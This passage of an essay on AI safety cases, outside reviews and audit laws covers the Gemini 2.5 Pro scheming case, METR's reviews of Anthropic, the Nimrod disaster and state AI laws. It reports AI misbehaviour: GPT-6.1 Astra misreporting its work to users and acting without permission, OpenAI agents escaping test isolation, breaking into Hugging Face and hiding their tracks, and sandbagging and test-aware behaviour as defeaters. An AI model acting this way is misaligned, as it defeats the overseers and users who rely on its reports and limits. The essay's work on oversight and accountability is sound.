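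The reviewers also built three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment. The first was that nobody had ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). This is a particular problem for a test of stealth, because a model that is very good at hiding its abilities might hide its skill at stealth too. The second was that human oversight works less well for AI systems than for employees, because AI systems work faster and produce more than people can check, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and supervisors may grow tired of alerts or trust the system too much. The third was that testing the finished product is never enough for a system that could cause severe harm. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also check the organisation that built the product and how it did the work.

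Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself but still expected its case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk remaining from these defeaters or explain why that risk was acceptable. The case also needed an expiry date, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that Google DeepMind says the model lacks. A model that understands its own situation and can plan creatively is more useful to customers, and may be better at scheming.

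It is unclear whether anyone signed the case off. Google DeepMind cites it in the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework, so the case may have supported a decision to deploy the model or may only have been research. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was research. They praise it as unusually explicit and attribute its gaps to the state of the field rather than to one company. Their review appeared in April 2026, nearly a year after the case and too late to affect the model's release.

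### METR's access at Anthropic

METR has had much better access for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

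Anthropic again shared an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have included more analysis in places. METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument, in another document, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report does not "adequately" support this conclusion, though the evaluators had also seen non-public material.

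This does not mean METR thinks the risk is high. An engineer who finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge has shown that they are a poor reason to think the bridge will stand, not that it will fall. Someone still has to decide whether to close the road while the designers correct the calculations.

Early access gives a developer time to improve its argument. METR (2026) reviewed versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report from 11 February and 3 March 2026, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. By contrast, Google DeepMind's reviewers spent part of their four person-months filling in missing information. They say that with closer contact, they might have quickly rejected the case and asked for that information.

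Confidential access requires the public to trust the reviewer about evidence the public cannot see. METR reduces this problem by discussing Anthropic's redactions in its review. thezvi quotes similar terms that Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 for its assessment of OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

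### Open hazards on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, had done most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the fleet had signed it off.

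The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air pipe near one of the fuel tanks. This danger had been part of the design for decades. In his view, a competent safety case would have identified it and prevented the accident.

BAE Systems had drawn up a list of hazards, which works much like a list of defeaters. When it handed over its work in 2004, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and about 30 per cent were "unclassified", with no severity rating. Haddon-Cave found that the company had given its customer the impression the task was complete and had deliberately not disclosed how much remained. The ministry's team accepted the work without checking it properly, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser,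 endorsed it. Almost everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years.

The sign-off was valid, and the fleet kept flying because of it, but it did not keep fuel away from the pipe. A safety case can be sound even if an accident follows, because a fatal fire with a one-in-a-million chance per flight may still happen on the next flight. The Nimrod's safety case was wrong because its assessment of the fire danger was mistaken, and a careful reader could have discovered this before the accident. Even a manager who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have counted the open hazards and refused to sign.

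Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong. Feakins and colleagues give the same warning about paper safety in AI, and note that the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

### Before the model exists

BAE Systems was writing about an aircraft that had been in service for decades, so it could describe the design's dangers but could not easily remove them. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are also starting too late. Most of the proposals they examined concern whether a finished model is safe to release. In older safety-critical industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system, and they keep it up to date until the system is retired. They consider an aircraft engine safe mainly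 because of decisions made while designing and building it, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence.

If the storage company had started its safety case before its supplier trained the agent, someone might have questioned the plan to base the agent's reward on the figure in the cost report, and the supplier could have changed it. Now that the agent is trained, the company has to search for a bad goal that the reward may have produced, or restrict what the agent can do in case it has one.

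A late safety case may also miss harm that happens before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge during development. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. A safety case that OpenAI wrote only for those models' public release would have come too late.

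Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The Nimrod case supports his view to some extent, since the people who wrote and approved the aircraft's safety case were looking for confirmation of what they already believed.

The best defence of safety cases is that they give critics something specific to dispute. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a safety case should be a "clear and checkable argument" for its conclusion. If Google DeepMind had announced only that its experts considered Gemini 2.5 Pro safe for internal use, outsiders could have doubted the claim but would have had no premise to test. Because the company wrote down its view that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, its reviewers could cite CrowdStrike as a counterexample.

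This defence works only if someone reads the case and the decision-makers take the objections seriously. BAE Systems' reports recorded the Nimrod's open hazards, so the customer could have found them. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strongest when those who write a case expect approval regardless of its contents. A company can reduce that danger by asking some of its reviewers to argue against the case, as Google DeepMind's outside reviewers did in their counter-cases.

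### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, partly addresses the complaint about timing. The company proposes to require structured safety documents before it continues any training of its most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

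OpenAI's guidelines cover both what training rewards and how the finished model behaves. Staff and AI agents would check the training tasks for opportunities to cheat and adjust the graders to penalise models that try. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes limits on how often a model may recognise a test before the developer has to stop, and a monitoring system that can pause a training run automatically. The newspaper adds that the guidelines do not cover deployment, so a separate review would have to decide whether anyone may use the model.

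In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi proposes that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve a training run. Staff would also record their dissents, including accounts, written beforehand, of how the run might go wrong. These are defeaters from people who know the system well, and the approvers would have them in writing before deciding. thezvi would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the power to stop a run isn't confined to one level of management. He considers the list a great improvement, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

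OpenAI also showed that month that its reviews can end in a refusal, when it cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more prone to exceed its authority. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

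If a review has never refused anything, outsiders can't easily tell whether the models were all good or the reviewers approve whatever they receive. The refusal is evidence that test results can change OpenAI's decision. But this was a fairly easy case. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an assistant that lies to them about its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but reviewers distrusted.

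The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also doesn't show how good the earlier model was. A company that rejects every model worse than the last one can keep its standard from falling, but the last one may already have been too deceptive. To decide whether it was, OpenAI needs a limit that doesn't depend on its previous releases, such as a maximum rate of false reports to users.

OpenAI hopes to give the same underlying model more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If one of these versions does better on honesty tests, the training may have made it more honest, or may have taught it to behave well when it suspects a test. The second possibility is serious, given the signs of evaluation awareness in the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The safety case for such a model should list this possibility as a defeater, and the higher score cannot resolve it.

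## What happens when an approved system proves unsafe

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, but a company may also discover a danger after approving a system. Suppose the directors approve the storage agent in January, and in March it destroys the only copy of a customer's contract in a way the safety case had ruled out. In Hart's example, the home side would still have won even if the fielder had proved that nobody had run. Whether the directors' mistake changes anything depends on the rules under which they approved the agent.

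### Four arrangements

Under the simplest arrangement, the agent keeps its permission, as Tottenham kept their win, and the customer has no claim. The directors could still change their minds, but they don't have to review the decision.

A second arrangement gives someone the right to reopen the decision on new evidence. An engineer, a customer or a regulator can show the directors the destroyed contract, and the directors then have to decide again. The value of this right depends on who holds it and how long it lasts. Leonel Herrera had new evidence, but Texas's 30-day deadline for presenting it had passed.

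Approval can also expire automatically, on a fixed date or after a specified event, such as the supplier retraining the agent. The company must then make its case again, even if nobody has discovered a mistake. But under a one-year approval, an undiscovered mistake can go uncorrected for a year.

Finally, the company may still be liable for harm caused by a system it approved. The agent had permission to work in March, but the customer can sue for the lost contract, and the directors' approval does not defeat her claim.

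A legal system can combine these arrangements. In Britain, most cars more than three years old must pass a safety test every year, so each pass expires. The police can prosecute a driver for bald tyres even if the car passed its test the week before. Expiry and reopening affect what someone may do next, while liability affects who pays for what has already happened.

### What an audit does in law

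On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law in America to require independent audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year.

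The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, and assesses its internal controls. The verdict is mainly on the company's conduct, so a developer that fully followed a poor plan could pass even if its model had dangerous goals.

Passing the audit does not protect the developer if the model later hurts someone. The Act does not make an audit a defence or require courts to presume that an audited developer took care. It leaves existing rights and remedies unchanged, so an injured person can still sue under any law that already allows it, but the Act gives her no right to sue over a breach of the Act itself. If a large developer skips the audit or breaks its own plan, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

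Another Illinois bill took the opposite approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the bill's official summary, publishing these documents would earn the protection whether or not anyone had found them to be correct.

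California considered giving AI developers stronger protection from lawsuits than it finally adopted. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions. In an early one, private organisations would have certified AI models, and a developer could have defeated a claim by proving that it held a certificate at the time of the injury, which is called an affirmative defence. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 describes an audit only as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

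The three versions could lead to different results in the same case. Suppose the storage agent's supplier passed an audit in January, learned of a serious fault in February and did nothing, and the fault destroyed the customer's contract in March. Under the first version, the supplier would probably have won by producing its certificate. Under the second, the customer would have had to overcome the presumption with evidence of the February discovery, most of which would be in the supplier's files. The presumption might have added less to her burden than it seems, since she would normally have to prove carelessness anyway, but it would have made the certificate the court's starting point. Under the enacted law, the court can weigh the audit alongside the supplier's emails about the fault.

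Under the enacted wording, an audit is evidence, so a court can give more weight to an audit that would probably have caught the fault than to one that almost any system would have passed. A conclusive defence would have given both audits the same effect.

SB 813 is also voluntary. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but no developer has to hire one. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write the criteria, and must publish a statement that the criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Earlier drafts let the certifying organisations withdraw a model's certificate. The final law creates no certificates for models, although the state may suspend or remove an organisation that misrepresents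 its findings or has a conflict of interest.

A companion law covers the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may audit the controls that California law requires for AI systems from 2029. Their reports must list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. If the system later fails, a reader can check whether the auditors had examined the part that went wrong. But the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

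The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives officials more power after a release. A developer needs no official approval to put a general-purpose model on the European market. But the European Commission may evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and may then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that follows an official European technical standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. This presumption concerns compliance with the Act, not the model's safety, and the Commission can still investigate.

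The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 neither protects nor penalises a company whose outside auditor approves a model that later causes harm, and it leaves existing law unchanged.

| Measure | What someone judges | Does a pass protect the developer? | What can follow if the judgment was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Whether the developer did what the Act and its own plan require | No | Lawsuits under other laws, penalties for breaches, a new audit each year |
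| California's SB 813 | An AI system's risks or controls, if the developer asks | Only as evidence that a court may weigh | Lawsuits under other laws, and possible suspension of the auditor |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Whether the developer has met its duties, and whether the model poses a serious risk | It may create a presumption of compliance | A request to change, withdraw or recall the model, and fines |
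| White House accord | Whether systems follow human intentions, among other things | No | Nothing under the accord |

None of the four makes an approval final in the way a scorer's ruling is. Illinois comes closest to automatic expiry, because last year's audit does not count for this year. But one annual audit could cover several models. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year.

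The American laws are weakest on reopening earlier decisions. In Illinois, a developer that learns of a "critical safety incident" must tell the state within 72 hours, or warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Officials then review the report and may pass it on. But the Act does not let them order a dangerous model off the market or set aside an earlier audit.

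### Two judgments that events overtook

In 2026 OpenAI twice had to reconsider a judgment that work could proceed. It disclosed in July that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work on long tasks. It had approved the model for use by its own staff, so no customer lost a product. The company gave and withdrew the permission itself, and no outsider had a right to demand either.

In the other case, an outsider had evidence before OpenAI did. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated, and by starting the test it had in effect judged that the isolation would hold. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

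OpenAI then allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 26 August, METR reported counting about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which had joined the attack. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The isolation had therefore failed on a much larger scale than a single agent's escape would suggest.

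OpenAI made several changes as a result. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to KJZZ, OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' activities over recent months and notifying the organisations they affected. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

Hugging Face had no right to reopen OpenAI's decision to run the test, but it had evidence of a break-in and was free to publish it. METR and Redwood could examine the records only because OpenAI let them. If the agents had done something less visible to Hugging Face, or if OpenAI had refused access, the public might have learned much less about why the original judgment was wrong.

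Even under the Illinois Act, a developer might not have to report a similar break-in. Most of the Act's critical incidents involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A less harmful attack counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Act also excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than produce deception, so a regulator could argue that the incident qualified. OpenAI could answer that the incident did not make a catastrophe more likely.

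### Who is able to contradict a verdict

A right to reopen an approval is worth little if nobody outside the company can find evidence against it. Outside evaluators are the obvious people to look for that evidence, but they usually depend on the company for money and access.

Illinois and California both let a developer pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. An auditor who reports a serious failure will keep this year's fee but may lose next year's. The state could remove this incentive to underreport failures by assigning auditors itself, but the Act does not provide for that.

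AB 1405 also restricts movement between auditors and the companies they audit. Someone who had an important role in the work under review during the past 12 months may not audit it, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version, also reproduced by CalMatters, would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law contains no such ban, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

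In Illinois, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. However, the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict her notes. It then publishes her report with its own redactions, which it must describe and justify. State officials also receive the redacted version. Readers can see that something is missing and roughly why, but they must trust the developer that the missing passage is a trade secret and not merely embarrassing. Apollo Research negotiated a stronger position for its assessment of OpenAI, under which the company may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

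Evaluators also need employees who will answer their questions and tell them where to look. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees over their contacts with an outside safety group. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and at least two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

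Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during that investigation. In a post quoted in the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody explained what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

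Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the former employees say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or reduce its work with METR.

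OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement on 9 October, quoted at length in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the letter about keeping advanced models open to monitoring.

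Nobody outside the company can decide between these accounts on the published evidence. Both could be true, because an employee may raise safety concerns and also break a rule about confidential material. The former employees' suspicion is understandable, since OpenAI dismissed people who had dealt with the investigators of its most embarrassing failure and gave no details publicly. But OpenAI has to protect its secrets, and evaluators would probably get less access if staff could share whatever they liked. Balesni invited the company to send the three its specific concerns. OpenAI said that it generally keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange would not resolve anything.

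An independent reviewer could examine the findings without publishing them, much as METR has read Anthropic's unredacted reports. Until someone does, only OpenAI can check the reporting verdict its investigation reached. The dismissals took effect whether or not that verdict was correct.

They may also affect people who did nothing wrong. Wang warned that staff would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired, without their ever learning why. An employee who believes this may answer an evaluator's question but not mention a log the evaluator forgot to request. OpenAI's November access agreements with four outside groups show that it did not abandon outside assessment, but they cannot show how freely its staff will talk.

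The new laws would give such employees limited help. The Illinois Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to certain state or federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers who work for auditors but does not mention those at the audited developers.

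### How much certainty developers need

Developers can reasonably object that an approval gives them no certainty if someone can always reopen it. They invest large sums before a model earns anything. If a regulator could withdraw permission at any time, or a court could ignore every audit, a developer might gain little by doing what the auditors asked. Settlement has value here too, since suppliers and the customers who build products on a model need to know whether they can rely on it next month.

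The objection is strongest against a voluntary scheme such as SB 813. An audit costs money and may produce a list of faults that an injured person could later use in court. In return, the developer gets a document that a judge may not find persuasive. The affirmative defence in the early draft would have given developers a much better reason to take part, and might have led to audits of some models that nobody will now audit.

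But a guarantee against liability weakens the reason to correct mistakes. Suppose the storage agent's supplier learns after approval that a fault will probably cost its customers £200,000, and that a repair would cost £30,000. If the certificate bars every claim, the supplier saves £30,000 by doing nothing, whereas if it had to pay for the harm, it would save £170,000 by making the repair. It might repair the fault anyway to protect its reputation, but the certificate would remove the financial reason to do so even though the supplier now knows the certificate was wrong.

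Developers can have a good deal of certainty without such a guarantee if approvals are limited and state their conditions. The directors might approve the storage agent for six months in one department, on condition that it cannot empty the holding folder and must stop if it destroys more than one irreplaceable file in a month. The supplier can then hire staff and buy servers for six months, because it knows what would end the approval sooner. It doesn't know whether the agent will meet the conditions, but that uncertainty comes from the agent, and a final approval would only have shifted the risk to the customers.

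A condition that the agent must remain "safe" is so vague that the directors could withdraw approval for almost any reason. A limit on destroyed files is clearer, but it works only if somebody notices the losses.

The rules can also protect a developer from most repeat complaints by requiring new evidence or a review method that the first panel did not use. A second panel that reads the same logs with the same skill is no more likely to be right than the first. A destroyed contract would count as new evidence, but a rival company's opinion that the first panel was too lenient would not.

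Conditions on an approval offer less protection when the decision is hard to reverse. The directors can switch off the storage agent in an afternoon, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies that strangers have already made. Reopening the approval after release would achieve almost nothing, so whoever approves publication needs much stronger evidence beforehand than the directors need for a six-month trial in one department.
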